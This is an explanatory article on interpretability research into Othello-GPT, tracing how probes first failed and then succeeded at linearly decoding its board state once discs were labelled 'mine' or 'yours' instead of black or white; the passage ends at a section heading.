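# How the board state in Othello-GPT went from nonlinearly to linearly decodable

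## What is Othello-GPT, and what does it mean to decode a board from it?

Othello-GPT is a small neural network that predicts the next move in Othello, a two-player board game. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Emergent World Representations*, and it has since become a common test case in interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain what happens inside neural networks. Li and colleagues trained it on lists of moves, without giving it the board or the rules, and then searched its internal numbers for a record of which discs stood where. Two studies of the same trained network reached different conclusions about the form this record takes. In 2022 a simple classifier failed to recover the colours of the discs, while a more flexible one succeeded. In 2023 the simple one succeeded too, after researchers changed how they labelled the discs.

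### The game

Othello uses an 8×8 board and discs that are black on one side and white on the other. Black moves first. A player must place a disc on an empty square so that one or more of the opponent's discs lie in an unbroken horizontal, vertical or diagonal line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello* calls this "outflanking". Every outflanked disc flips to the mover's colour. A player who cannot outflank anything forfeits the turn. The game ends when neither player can move, and whoever has more discs wins.

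Four discs occupy the centre at the start. Li and colleagues name each square by a row letter and a column number, so that C4 lies directly below B4. Black starts on D4 and E5, White on D5 and E4, and Black has four legal openings: C5, D6, E3 and F4. Suppose Black plays E3. The white disc on E4 now lies between black discs on E3 and E5, so it flips. White replies with D3, which traps the black disc on D4 between D3 and D5, and that disc flips in turn. The middle of the board changes like this (B for black, W for white, a dot for empty):

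```
     start          after Black E3     after White D3

     3 4 5 6           3 4 5 6            3 4 5 6
  C  . . . .        C  . . . .         C  . . . .
  D  . B W .        D  . B W .         D  W W W .
  E  . W B .        E  B B B .         E  B B B .
  F  . . . .        F  . . . .         F  . . . .
```

The written record of this game is just "E3, D3". To reconstruct the board, a reader has to work out who made each move and which discs flipped.

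### The network and its training

Othello-GPT is a transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models. A language model predicts the next token (a word or word fragment) from the ones before it, and Othello-GPT does the same with moves. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. The four centre squares need no tokens because they start full. The network has 8 layers, each with 8 attention heads, and represents every move as a vector of 512 numbers. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) gives its size as 25.3 million parameters, far fewer than a commercial language model has.

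The training data were 20 million synthetic games in which a program picked each move at random from the legal ones. A full game has 60 moves. The network receives the first 59 and, after each, outputs a probability for every possible next move. Training adjusts its weights to raise the probability of the move that came next, and does not reward good play. Because the moves are random, the network predicts best by identifying the legal moves and giving each the same probability. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that the trained network learns to do this.

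Li and colleagues tested the network at every step of games it had not seen in training. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorisation cannot explain this, because a copy trained only on games that never opened with C5, which excludes a quarter of all possible games, still had an error of only 0.02% on ordinary games. The top prediction is a forgiving measure, though. Cao and colleagues added up the probability the network gives to all illegal moves and found that the total grows as the game goes on, reaching 7.1% at move 58. Li and colleagues also trained a model on four-fifths of about 140,000 human championship games, keeping the rest for validation, and its top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time. Most later work uses the version trained on random games, which is what "Othello-GPT" usually means.

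Which moves are legal depends on the board, and the board is a complicated function of the moves so far. A square stays empty until its token appears in the list, but a disc's colour is harder to track because later moves can flip it. If Black continues the game above with C5, the new disc traps D5 in column 5 against the black disc on E5, and D4 on the diagonal against the black disc on E3. D4 has then gone from black to white and back to black in three moves, although nobody has played on it. A move can also flip discs several squares away, since a disc placed at one end of a row can flip as many as six others when a disc of the same colour is at the far end.

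A programmer would predict legal moves by keeping a board and updating it after every move. Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, points out that a transformer cannot work that way because it has a fixed number of layers, eight in this case, and has to compute the board after every move in parallel. So it was an open question whether the network worked out a board or relied on many statistical regularities about which moves tend to follow which. In The Gradient's *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?*, Kenneth Li compares the network to a crow outside a window that hears two players call their moves, never sees the board, and starts calling legal moves itself.

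### Reading a board out of 512 numbers

The place to look for a board is the residual stream, the vector of 512 numbers that the network keeps for each move in the list. It begins as a learned vector for the square just played. Each layer then computes something from it and adds the result back. With x for the vector that enters a layer, the update has two steps:

```
x_mid = x + head_1 + head_2 + ... + head_8
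x_new = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)
```

The eight attention heads bring in information from earlier moves, never from later ones. The MLP, a small feed-forward network, transforms what the vector already holds. After the last layer, a final set of weights turns the vector into scores for the 60 possible next moves. Because of this design, the residual stream at any depth is the sum of everything that the earlier parts of the network have written. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) stress this point in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* and credit it to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*.

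To decode a board from Othello-GPT is to recover it with a probe, a classifier that predicts some chosen property from a frozen network's internal activations. Li and colleagues ran partial games through the network and copied the residual stream at the latest move, a vector of 512 numbers, one layer at a time. They replayed the same moves in an ordinary Othello program to get the true contents of all 64 squares. Then they trained a separate probe for each square on 80% of these pairs of vectors and boards and tested it on the other 20%. A high test score means that the vector contains enough information to recover the square, in a form that this type of classifier can extract.

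The type matters a great deal. A linear probe computes

softmax(Wx),

where x is the vector of 512 activations and W is a table of weights with one row for each possible answer. Each row produces a score: multiply every activation by its weight and add up the products. Softmax turns the three scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total, so the answer with the highest score wins. A probe for the whole board needs 64 × 3 = 192 such rows, or 98,304 weights, as Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) count them in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*. The nonlinear probe of Li and colleagues puts one extra step in the middle:

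softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂x)).

Here W₂ computes weighted sums, called hidden units. ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, and W₁ combines the results into the three scores.

A linear probe can only separate two answers with a flat cut through the 512-dimensional space, so it can't detect some simple patterns. Suppose two of the activations, a and b, are each either +1 or −1, and the property of interest is whether they agree. A linear probe would need a weighted sum that is higher at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) than at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No weights achieve this, because the two points in each pair are opposites, so their scores sum to zero and both pairs have the same average. Adding a constant shifts both averages equally. A nonlinear probe can distinguish the two cases with four hidden units. ReLU(a + b) + ReLU(−a − b) equals 2 when the activations agree and 0 when they differ, and ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b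 − a) does the reverse.

This flexibility makes a nonlinear probe's success harder to interpret. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Melanie Mitchell considers the case where the activations hold only a compressed copy of the move list. A sufficiently powerful nonlinear probe could learn to unpack the moves and work out each square itself, so its success wouldn't show that the network had computed the board. A linear probe is too weak to do that, so if it succeeds, the network must already have done the difficult part of the computation.

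Whether a linear probe is enough also matters for the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a network represents each property it has learned to distinguish, such as "this square is empty", as a direction in the space of its activations. On this view, the strength of the property for a given input is how far the activation vector extends along that direction, which a single weighted sum can compute.

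Lee and colleagues list properties for which researchers have found such directions in language models, including sentiment, toxicity and the tendency to refuse a request. If the hypothesis holds generally, interpretability becomes much easier. Because the residual stream is a sum, a weighted sum of it splits exactly into one contribution from each head and each MLP, so researchers can trace a property back to the parts of the network that wrote it. Nanda and colleagues still described the hypothesis as controversial in 2023. Lee and colleagues' reservation is that a set of separate directions leaves out structure. For example, a list of 192 directions does not show that "D4 is empty" and "D4 is occupied by the current player" concern the same square.

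### Labels and baselines

The experimenter chooses a probe's labels, and the probe learns to sort activations into them as well as its form allows. Li and colleagues labelled every square black, white or empty, as a spectator would, although the move tokens don't specify colour. Nanda and colleagues trained one probe to detect which discs the latest move had flipped. Another, which reopened the question of whether the board is linearly decodable, labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. A low score is therefore evidence only about one combination of labels and probe type, and different labels might have done better.

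A classifier's score should also be compared with what is achievable without looking at the network's activations. The simplest baseline is to answer "empty" for every square. After move t the board holds 4 + t discs, so 60 − t squares are empty. Over the 59 positions that the network processes in a full game, the number of empty squares falls from 59 to 1 and averages 30 out of 64. Always answering "empty" is therefore right about 47% of the time and wrong about 53% of the time.

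Li and colleagues give two figures for the error of this guess, 52.95% in their main text and 47% in a footnote. The count of empty squares supports the main text, and the footnote's 47% appears to be the accuracy, mislabeled as error. The gap between 52.95% and 53.1% may come from games that end before the board is full, since these lack the most crowded positions.

A better baseline than the constant guess is to answer with the most common label for each square at each move number. Nanda and colleagues found these labels from 60,000 training games, and this method is right 61.8% of the time, still with no access to the network. Li and colleagues also trained probes on a copy of Othello-GPT with random, untrained weights. Those probes beat the constant guess because even a random network passes along some information about which moves it received, so probes on the trained network should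 be compared with probes on the random one. A probe gives a null result when it fails to beat a suitable baseline like these. How much a null result counts depends on the baseline and on the labels that the researchers gave the probe.

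## Why did the 2022 study conclude that the board was encoded nonlinearly?

Li and colleagues based their conclusion on two experiments. They compared how well linear and nonlinear probes recover the board from Othello-GPT's activations, then used the nonlinear probes to edit those activations and checked whether the predicted moves changed to match the edited board. Both experiments used absolute labels, which mark each square as black, white or empty.

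### The probe scores

Li and colleagues probed the network trained on random games, the network trained on championship games, and an untrained copy with random weights. The table gives the percentage of squares the probes got wrong after each of the eight layers.

| Layer | Linear, untrained | Linear, championship games | Linear, random games | Nonlinear, untrained | Nonlinear, championship games | Nonlinear, random games |
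|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.7 | 24.2 | 21.9 | 25.5 | 12.8 | 11.3 |
| 2 | 27.1 | 23.8 | 20.5 | 25.4 | 10.3 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 27.6 | 23.7 | 20.4 | 25.5 | 9.5 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 28.0 | 23.6 | 20.6 | 25.8 | 9.4 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 28.3 | 23.6 | 21.1 | 26.0 | 9.8 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 28.5 | 23.7 | 21.6 | 26.2 | 10.5 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 28.7 | 23.8 | 22.2 | 26.2 | 11.4 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 28.9 | 24.3 | 23.1 | 26.4 | 12.4 | 4.6 |

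The linear probes did poorly on every network. Their lowest error rate, 20.4% after layer 3 of the network trained on random games, is about 13 wrong squares out of 64. They got about 18 squares wrong at the same depth in the untrained network, so training had made the board only slightly easier for them to read. The error also stayed between 20.4% and 23.1% across layers, though it should have fallen steeply with depth if the network worked out the colours layer by layer and stored each one as a direction. Li and colleagues note that whether a square is occupied is a linear function of the move list, so the hard part was decoding the colours.

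The nonlinear probes had a hidden layer of 128 units, according to *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (Brodjian, Hobley and Perona, 2026), which reused the design. A nonlinear probe for one square therefore had 65,920 weights, while a linear one had 1,536. On the network trained on random games, the nonlinear probes' error fell at every layer up to the seventh, where it was 1.7%, or about one wrong square per board. It rose to 4.6% after layer 8, probably because the vector leaving that layer is used directly to compute the scores for the next move, so no later part of the network needs the whole board.

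On the untrained network, the nonlinear probes beat the linear ones by only 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points. This answers much of Mitchell's worry about nonlinear probes, because probes of the same size could not work out the board from the untrained network's record of the moves. Their success on the trained network therefore depended on something that training had put into the activations.

The probe results for the network trained on championship games fall between those for the other two networks. Its linear probes did almost as badly as those on the untrained network, while its nonlinear probes reached their lowest error, 9.4%, at layer 4 and did worse in later layers. It had far less training data than the other trained network and predicted illegal moves far more often. So of the two trained networks, the one that had learned the rules better was also the one whose board state the probes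 could decode more accurately.

The gap between the linear and nonlinear probes was not due to chance. Li and colleagues repeated the experiment 100 times with different random seeds, and the standard deviations were at most 0.10 percentage points. When Nanda and colleagues repeated the comparison on absolute labels in 2023, the best linear probe was right on 75.0% of squares and the best nonlinear probe on 98.7%.

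Li and colleagues also varied the number of hidden units and found that larger probes were more accurate. They reasoned that a larger probe can capture more of what the activations contain. But a larger probe can also do more computation itself, so the same trend would appear if the network had only partly computed the board state and the probe did the rest. In a related test, they grouped squares by how long each had been in its current state. Probes with a moderate number of hidden units were most accurate on squares that had kept their state for some time but not too long. Li and colleagues inferred that the network takes a while to encode a change and later loses information about older ones.

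Li and colleagues also looked for the shape of the board in the probes' weights. They took one weight vector for each square, compressed the 64 vectors to three dimensions and joined the points for neighbouring squares. The result was a jumbled grid for the untrained network and, for the trained one, a shape that Kenneth Li compares in The Gradient to a cloth draped over a ball. As they suggest, the grid may only reflect that neighbouring squares tend to have related contents. It is not evidence about whether the code for each square is linear.

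### Editing the board inside the network

A probe can find information that the network never uses. To test whether the board affects the predicted moves, Li and colleagues used a five-step procedure in which they changed the activations so that the nonlinear probe's output showed a different board, then let the network continue from there.

1. Run a partial game through the network. Call the board at that point B.
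2. Pick one square and a new state for it, such as black instead of white. The board with this single change is B′.
3. At a chosen starting layer, take the 512 activations x for the latest move and adjust them by gradient descent until the probe's output matches B′.
4. Let the network compute the next layer from the edited activations, then edit the result in the same way. Repeat this up to the last layer.
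5. Compare the network's top predictions with the legal moves on B′.

Each adjustment in step 3 follows the formula

x′ = x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x,

where p(x) is the probe's output, L is the cross-entropy loss, which measures how far that output is from B′, and α sets the size of the step. Training a probe uses the same kind of formula, but there the activations stay fixed and the probe's weights change. Here the weights stay fixed and the activations change.

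Step 4 is necessary because the edit changes only the vector for the latest move. The vectors for earlier moves still carry information that implies the old colour, and attention heads in later layers keep moving that information into the edited vector. In one case, Li and colleagues changed the disc on C4 after layer 5, and the probe found the old colour again after layer 6. When they repeated the edit at the later layers, the old colour stopped coming back.

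Editing worked best when it started at layer 4, with five edits in a row. Before that layer, the network has not yet formed a reliable board to edit. If the edits start in the deepest layers, the probe's output changes, but too little computation remains for the new board to affect the moves. (An appendix gives layer 5 as the best starting point, but its errors for that layer, 0.19 to 0.77, are all higher than the main result from layer 4.) Li and colleagues also tried adding a penalty for disturbing the other 63 squares, which did not clearly help.

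An example shows how the scoring works. After the moves E3 and D3 it is Black's turn. Suppose the edit turns the disc on D4 from white to black. Asterisks mark Black's legal moves:

```
     real board           edited board

     2 3 4 5 6            2 3 4 5 6
  C  * * * * *         C  * * . * *
  D  . W W W .         D  * W B W *
  E  . B B B .         E  . B B B .
```

Black can no longer play C4, because a disc there would not trap any white discs, but D2 and D6 have become legal. Six moves are legal on the edited board, so the test takes the network's six most probable moves and counts as errors any illegal moves among the six and any legal moves missing from them. If the edit had no effect and the network still favoured the five moves in row C, it would make two or four errors, depending on its sixth choice.

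Li and colleagues ran 1,000 cases in which legal play could have produced the edited board. The average number of errors was 0.12, compared with 2.68 without an edit. The number of predictions always equals the number of legal moves, so each illegal move predicted means that a legal one was missed, and errors come in pairs. An average of 0.12 therefore means that the predictions were perfect in at least about 94% of cases.

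Another 1,000 cases used boards that no legal game can reach. The edited board above is one, because only E3 followed by D3 can fill those six squares, and White's D3 always flips D4. The average error on these boards was 0.06, compared with 2.59 without an edit. The network cannot have memorised which moves are legal in these positions, because it cannot have seen them in training.

Accurate probes do not guarantee that such edits will work. Brodjian and colleagues trained networks on simplified versions of Othello and applied gradient edits of this kind, with relative labels. Probes decoded the board accurately in every version, but the edits became less effective with each simplification of the rules.

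*Large language models learn to represent the world*, a summary of the study posted in January 2023, raises the possibility that the network stores only the legal moves, and that the probe infers the colours from them, since legal moves reveal a good deal about the board. An edit would then change the stored legal moves directly, and its success would not be evidence that the network represents a board. The probe scores make this unlikely. When five squares are empty, there are at most 32 possible sets of legal moves, far too few to determine the colours of 59 discs. A probe that relied on legal moves alone would therefore have a large error late in the game. But the last ten positions make up about a sixth of a game, so an average error of 1.7% allows an error of at most about 10% there.

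Li and colleagues also used the edits to find which squares mattered for a given prediction. They changed the colour of one disc at a time and recorded how much the probability of the predicted move dropped. For the network trained on random games, the squares with large effects were almost always those that made the move legal, namely the opponent's discs in the line and the player's own disc at its far end. When a move trapped discs along more than one line, the network still treated it as legal after one line was broken, which is correct under the rules. For the network trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, as one would expect from training on strategic play.

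### Why a nonlinear code seemed the best explanation

Li and colleagues concluded that the representation "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way". This was a reasonable inference because linear probes got about a fifth of the squares wrong, even with plenty of data and eight layers to try, while nonlinear probes succeeded. The results on the untrained network suggested that the nonlinear probes were not doing the whole computation themselves, and the edits showed that the representation they found affects the network's moves. *Large language models learn to represent the world* similarly concluded from the linear probes' failure that the network does not simply have a neuron for E3.

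The linear probes failed to decode whether discs were black or white, and Li and colleagues treated this as a failure to decode the board linearly at all. They did not test whether a linear probe could find another description of the discs from which their colours could be worked out.

Nanda described the two remaining explanations. The network might store the board in a nonlinear code that later layers can use directly. Or it might store simpler features linearly, each as its own direction, and the nonlinear probe might combine them into black, white and empty.

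The example of two activations a and b, each +1 or −1, shows how the second explanation could work. Suppose the network stores a and b separately and an experimenter trains probes to predict whether they agree. Linear probes fail, but a probe with four hidden units succeeds. An experimenter who saw only these results could easily conclude that the network stores agreement nonlinearly, when in fact the probe computes it from a and b.

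The comparison with an untrained network doesn't rule out that the probe computes part of the board state itself. It shows only that a small probe can't compute the board from a raw record of the moves. A trained network has learned to compute useful intermediate features, and if only one short step remains between those features and the board, the probe's hidden layer can compute it.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, who all worked on the 2022 study, later argued in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) that a simple function must be able to read a world model from the activations. Otherwise, they say, a successful probe may show little more than that the input contained enough information. They count both linear functions and two-layer networks with a limited number of neurons as simple. The 2022 probes can meet this standard, so the finding that Othello-GPT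 has a model of the board doesn't depend on the board being encoded linearly. But a probe that is simple by this definition can still combine features, as the four-unit probe does.

Researchers disagreed about which explanation was right before anyone knew the answer. According to Nanda, who heard about the discussion second-hand, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah went on record predicting that the probe was computing on top of an underlying linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, who co-wrote the 2022 study, thought the representation was truly nonlinear.

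Nanda also expected linear features, because a transformer consists mostly of matrix multiplications and can easily use information stored as directions. But the successful edits were moderate evidence against this. Nanda wrote that a truly nonlinear code would have meant giving up many beliefs about how computations correspond to activations and weights, and would have made reverse-engineering networks look less promising.

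### Why the edits could not settle the question

The edits seem to favour a nonlinear code because they relied on a nonlinear probe and they worked. But they would also work if the network stored linear features and the probe combined them. The small example makes this precise. Because ReLU(u) + ReLU(−u) equals the absolute value of u, the four-unit probe computes two scores:

agree = |a + b|  
differ = |a − b|

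Suppose a = 1 and b = 0.8. The scores are 1.8 and 0.2, so the probe's answer is "agree". Now use gradient descent to make it "differ". As long as a is larger than the absolute value of b, the gap between the scores is

agree − differ = (a + b) − (a − b) = 2b.

This gap does not depend on a, so its gradient with respect to a is zero and the edit changes only b, lowering it until it becomes negative and the answer changes to "differ". The activations have moved along a single direction, and any later layer that reads b with a weighted sum now receives the opposite sign and responds accordingly. An observer would find that a linear probe could not replace the nonlinear one, and that a gradient edit through the nonlinear probe changed the network's behaviour as predicted, even though the network never stored agreement.

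The edits to Othello-GPT did not show whether its board code was linear or nonlinear. Gradient descent finds whatever change in the 512 activations alters the probe's output. If the probe combines linear features, the edit can work by changing one of them. If the network uses a truly nonlinear code, the edit can work by moving the activations from one part of that code to another. Li and colleagues measured only the predicted moves, which would be the same in both cases. The edits are still strong evidence that the information the probe uses also affects the moves. Nanda interpreted them this way, despite some distrust of gradient descent, which can easily push activations far from anything the network normally produces. Nanda and colleagues later achieved about the same accuracy by adding a single vector at each layer.

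*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that a successful edit can reveal little about a network when the method allows arbitrary nonlinear functions. It examines a test of whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. Researchers pass the network's activations through an invertible function, replace some of the resulting numbers with those from a different input, apply the inverse function, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Sutter and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, if the function can be as complex as necessary, any network that solves a task can pass this test for any algorithm that solves the same task. One of these assumptions is that each layer preserves all the information about the input.

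They also tried it on Pythia, a family of language models. The task was to complete sentences such as "Kristi gave it to" with the name of the other person mentioned earlier. With nonlinear functions, models with random weights passed the test perfectly, even though these models could not do the task.

This result does not carry over directly to Othello-GPT. Sutter and colleagues trained their functions to make the edits succeed, whereas Li and colleagues trained their probes only to read the board and found separately that the edits succeeded. Sutter and colleagues' proof also shows only that a suitable function exists, not that researchers can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. But their experiments show that a successful nonlinear edit is weak evidence about how a network stores information. Linear functions, by contrast, came close to passing the test on a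 Pythia model with 410 million parameters only once the model's training was complete, in line with its progress on the task.

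## How was the better labelling found, and what did the linear probe then score?

Nanda showed in March 2023 that the board state was linearly decodable, after about 20 hours of work on the network that Li and colleagues had released. He had never trained a probe before. He first considered taking apart one of the nonlinear probes, but that looked laborious, so he studied how the network computes whether a move is legal. He found the new labels through that work, not by trying a list of possible ones.

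### Changing the last move of a game

He used activation patching, a way of finding which parts of a network matter for one decision. A researcher runs the network on two nearly identical inputs, copies an internal value from one run into the other, and measures how much the output changes. Most of the network does the same thing in both runs, so copying a value can change the output only if that part responds to the difference between the inputs.

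Such a pair is hard to build in Othello because changing an early move usually makes some later ones illegal. Nanda therefore took the first 30 moves of an arbitrary game and changed only the last, from H1 to G1. (He numbers columns from 0, so he calls these squares H0 and G0.) The next player could legally play C1 after H1 but not after G1. Nanda tracked the network's score for C1 on a scale where 0 is its value after G1 and 1 is its value after H1.

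He first patched the output of each whole layer. The MLPs of the first, sixth and seventh layers had large effects, the fifth layer's MLP and the last layer's attention heads had small ones, and the rest had none. Each MLP has 2,048 neurons. A neuron computes a weighted sum of the residual stream, passes it through a nonlinear function, and adds the result to the stream along a fixed direction. Patching all of the roughly 16,000 neurons would have been slow, so he tested the ones whose activity differed most between the two runs.

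When Nanda copied values from the G1 run into the H1 run, no single neuron was necessary. This was unsurprising, because Li and colleagues had trained the network with dropout, which switches off random parts during training and so encourages backups. When he copied values in the other direction, several neurons helped, and neuron 1393 in layer 5 restored 75% of the difference in the C1 score on its own. Layer 5 is the sixth layer, since Nanda also numbers layers from 0.

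### A neuron that responds to both colours

To see what the neuron responds to, Nanda ran the network on 50 games, about 3,000 positions, and examined the 30 positions where the neuron was most active. Within a game it was active on alternate moves, but in some games those were Black's turns and in others White's. Some of the 30 positions had a black disc on D2 and a white one on E3, and others had the reverse.

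An ordinary average of the boards can hide such a pattern. If black counts as 1, white as −1 and empty as 0, equal numbers of the two cases average to 0 on both squares, as if the squares were always empty. So he multiplied the board by −1 on every other move and averaged again. This time D2 averaged 1 and E3 averaged −1, which meant that the disc on D2 belonged to the player who had just moved and the disc on E3 to the player about to move.

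C1, D2 and E3 are adjacent on a diagonal. If C1 is empty, these are exactly the conditions under which the player about to move can play there and trap the disc on D2. The neuron therefore detects one way C1 can be legal, whichever colour is to move, and raises the network's score for C1. This would also explain the patching result. G1, unlike H1, is on a diagonal with E3, so playing G1 could flip the disc on E3 and break the line.

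This account of the neuron is incomplete. When Nanda checked it on a larger set of positions, the pattern was present in nearly all the cases where the neuron was most active, but the neuron's activity was negative in many other positions with the pattern. The neuron also slightly raises the score for D2, which cannot be a legal move if a disc is already there. Still, it was a useful clue, and he found a few other neurons with clear patterns on the flipped boards but not on the ordinary ones.

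He then wrote down a hypothesis that linear probes might have failed because the game is turn-based and the network represents whose disc is on a square rather than its colour. A direction in the activations might mean "belongs to the player about to move", who is black in half the positions and white in the other half. No single direction would then mean "black" in every position, so a linear probe trained to find black discs in all positions would fail. He had seen an earlier hint of this in attention heads that attend only to every other move, but had not recognised what it meant.

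### Relative labels

Relative labels mark each square as mine, yours or empty from the viewpoint of the player about to move. The diagram shows the opening from the background section (E3, D3) followed by Black's C5. The upper boards use absolute labels (B for black, W for white), and the lower boards use relative labels (M for mine, Y for yours).

```
             after Black E3    after White D3    after Black C5
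             White to move     Black to move     White to move

3 4 5 6           3 4 5 6           3 4 5 6
  absolute   C  . . . .        C  . . . .        C  . . B .
             D  . B W .        D  W W W .        D  W B B .
             E  B B B .        E  B B B .        E  B B B .

  relative   C  . . . .        C  . . . .        C  . . Y .
             D  . Y M .        D  Y Y Y .        D  M Y Y .
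             E  Y Y Y .        E  M M M .        E  Y Y Y .
```

The disc on E4 is black in all three positions, but its relative label changes from "yours" to "mine" and back to "yours". The disc on D4 changes from black to white and back to black, but its relative label is "yours" every time.

A disc's label depends on who owns the disc and whose viewpoint the label uses, and a move can change both. If a move leaves a disc alone, only the viewpoint changes, so the label changes. If a move flips a disc, the owner changes as well, and the label stays the same. The disc belonged to the mover's opponent, so the mover called it "yours". It now belongs to the mover, so the next player also calls it "yours".

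The exception is a forfeited turn, after which the same player moves again and the viewpoint does not change. Swapping the labels on every second move therefore goes wrong in some games, mostly near the end, so *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* (Baldwin, 2024) instead converts each board according to who is to move. Without forfeited turns the conversion is simple. *othello gpt 0* (2025), a replication on a 6×6 board, labels black 1 and white −1 and only has to multiply every second board by −1. The conversion loses no information, because anyone who knows whose turn it is can turn mine and yours back into black and white.

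"Mine" could equally well refer to the player who has just moved. The words mine and yours would swap in every position, but the discs would fall into the same two groups, and a probe would learn the same weights with two rows exchanged. Researchers' conventions vary. Nanda first thought in terms of the next and the previous player, and credits Chris Olah with the clearer "my" and "their". In their later paper, Nanda and colleagues treat black as mine on odd timesteps, so "mine" is the player about to move if the count starts at 0, and the player who has just moved if it starts at 1.

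### Separate probes for odd and even moves

Nanda first tested the hypothesis with the original labels of black, white and empty, because writing the code to flip them seemed like more trouble. He trained one linear probe on odd moves, when Black was to play, one on even moves, when White was, and one on all moves. Black pieces are always "mine" on odd moves and "yours" on even moves, so if the hypothesis was right, a linear probe should work within each set even though it had failed on the two combined.

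Both separate probes were nearly perfect. He trained them on activations after the seventh layer, using four million games, which he says was far more than necessary. His task was somewhat easier than Li and colleagues' because he left out the first and last five moves of each game, where the network seemed to behave unusually. On the first move, for example, the norm of the residual stream is about 20 times as large as on any other.

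High scores on each half did not confirm the hypothesis, because two separate probes would also have scored well if the network used unrelated directions for black discs on Black's turns and on White's turns. Applying one probe to the other half of the data rules this out. When its black and white outputs were swapped, the odd-move probe did fairly well on even moves without further training, though worse on the corner squares. The even-move probe also transferred to odd moves. For each square, the direction separating black from white in one probe was close to the negative of the direction in the other.

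So the network uses nearly the same direction for a square on both players' turns, and that direction tracks who owns the disc. The transfer is stronger evidence for this than either probe's accuracy, because nothing in the odd-move probe's training would have made it work on even moves. The directions were also fairly stable across layers. The probe worked well two layers before the one he trained it on, and less well three layers before or one layer after.

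### The 2023 scores

Nanda called the post a quick project that probably had errors in the details. In September 2023 he published more careful measurements with Lee, who ran all the experiments, and Wattenberg, who had expected a truly nonlinear code. They trained a separate linear probe at each depth, using relative labels and combining odd and even moves. They had 3.5 million training games, although the probes stopped improving after about 100,000 samples, and they tested the probes on 1,000 held-out games.

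The table gives the percentage of squares that each probe got right. The rows follow the paper's numbering of depths, from 0 to 7.

| Depth | Linear, untrained network | Linear, absolute | Nonlinear, absolute | Linear, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.0 | 62.2 | 63.4 | 90.9 |
| 1 | 35.1 | 74.8 | 88.6 | 94.8 |
| 2 | 33.9 | 74.9 | 93.3 | 97.2 |
| 3 | 35.5 | 75.0 | 96.3 | 98.3 |
| 4 | 34.8 | 75.0 | 97.5 | 99.0 |
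| 5 | 34.7 | 74.9 | 98.3 | 99.4 |
| 6 | 34.4 | 74.8 | 98.7 | 99.6 |
| 7 | 34.5 | 74.4 | 98.3 | 99.5 |

With absolute labels, the best linear probe misclassified 25% of the squares, an average of 16 per board. With relative labels, the best one misclassified 0.4%, or about one square in every four boards. The network and the type of probe were the same, so the labels account for the difference. The linear probe on relative labels was also more accurate than the best nonlinear probe on absolute labels, which misclassified 1.3%. In the 2022 design, a nonlinear probe has about 43 times as many weights as a linear one.

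The depths do not seem to match across the columns. In the two columns with absolute labels, depth 0 appears to be the residual stream before the first layer, which contains only the latest move and its place in the list. The scores there are close to the 61.8% baseline of guessing each square's most common state. A score of 90.9% on relative labels is not possible at that depth, because Nanda and colleagues report elsewhere in the paper that a probe there can tell empty squares from occupied ones only 76.8% of the time, and naming the owner as well is harder. The column for relative labels therefore probably starts after the first layer and runs one layer deeper than the other two. With the depths realigned, the linear probe on relative labels still beats the nonlinear probe by 0.7 to 2.3 percentage points at every depth where both have a score.

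The untrained network is a poor baseline because it scores only 34% to 37%, below the 47% from always answering "empty". The 61.8% guess is a better comparison.

The relative probes also become less accurate near the end of the game, which the averages do not show. Nanda and colleagues could not tell whether the network has trouble computing the board at that stage or no longer needs all of it to find the legal moves.

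### The result in other networks

All of these figures come from a single set of weights, released by Li and colleagues. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own network with 8 layers and 8 heads on random games and probed it with both kinds of labels. The best linear probe was right on 75.8% of squares with absolute labels and 99.5% with relative labels. With relative labels, the accuracies from the first layer to the eighth were 90.8, 94.8, 97.1, 98.3, 99.1, 99.5, 99.5 and 99.5%. Each is within 0.1 percentage points of the corresponding entry in the table's last column, which also supports the reading that this column starts after the first layer.

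Hazineh and colleagues then trained smaller networks, down to one with a single layer and a single attention head. That network predicted a legal move about 95% of the time, compared with over 99% for the larger ones. Linear probes with relative labels decoded the board from all of the networks, and their accuracy after a given layer was about the same however many layers the network had. However, they found no sign that the one-layer network used its representation of the board to choose moves.

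Baldwin also trained a new network on 5 million games instead of 20 million. Linear probes with relative labels, each trained on all the positions from 10,000 games, were more than 97% accurate in each of the last four layers.

Two later studies trained their own probes and found similar accuracy. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* reports 99.4% on 10,000 test games for probes trained on 50,000 games. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, used the released weights and got 74% with absolute labels and 99% with relative ones.

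Garg also measured the accuracy possible without the network's activations, using a classifier that uses which player placed each disc but does not compute flips. It was right on 80% of squares with absolute labels and 81% with relative labels. The linear probe on absolute labels did worse than this classifier, so its score is no evidence that the network tracks flips. The linear probe on relative labels beat the classifier by 18 points, which it could only do by reading the effects of flips from the activations. If the classifier would score about the same on the games that Hazineh and colleagues used, their 90.8% after a single layer means that even one layer computes some of the flips.

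## Why does changing the labels turn failure into success?

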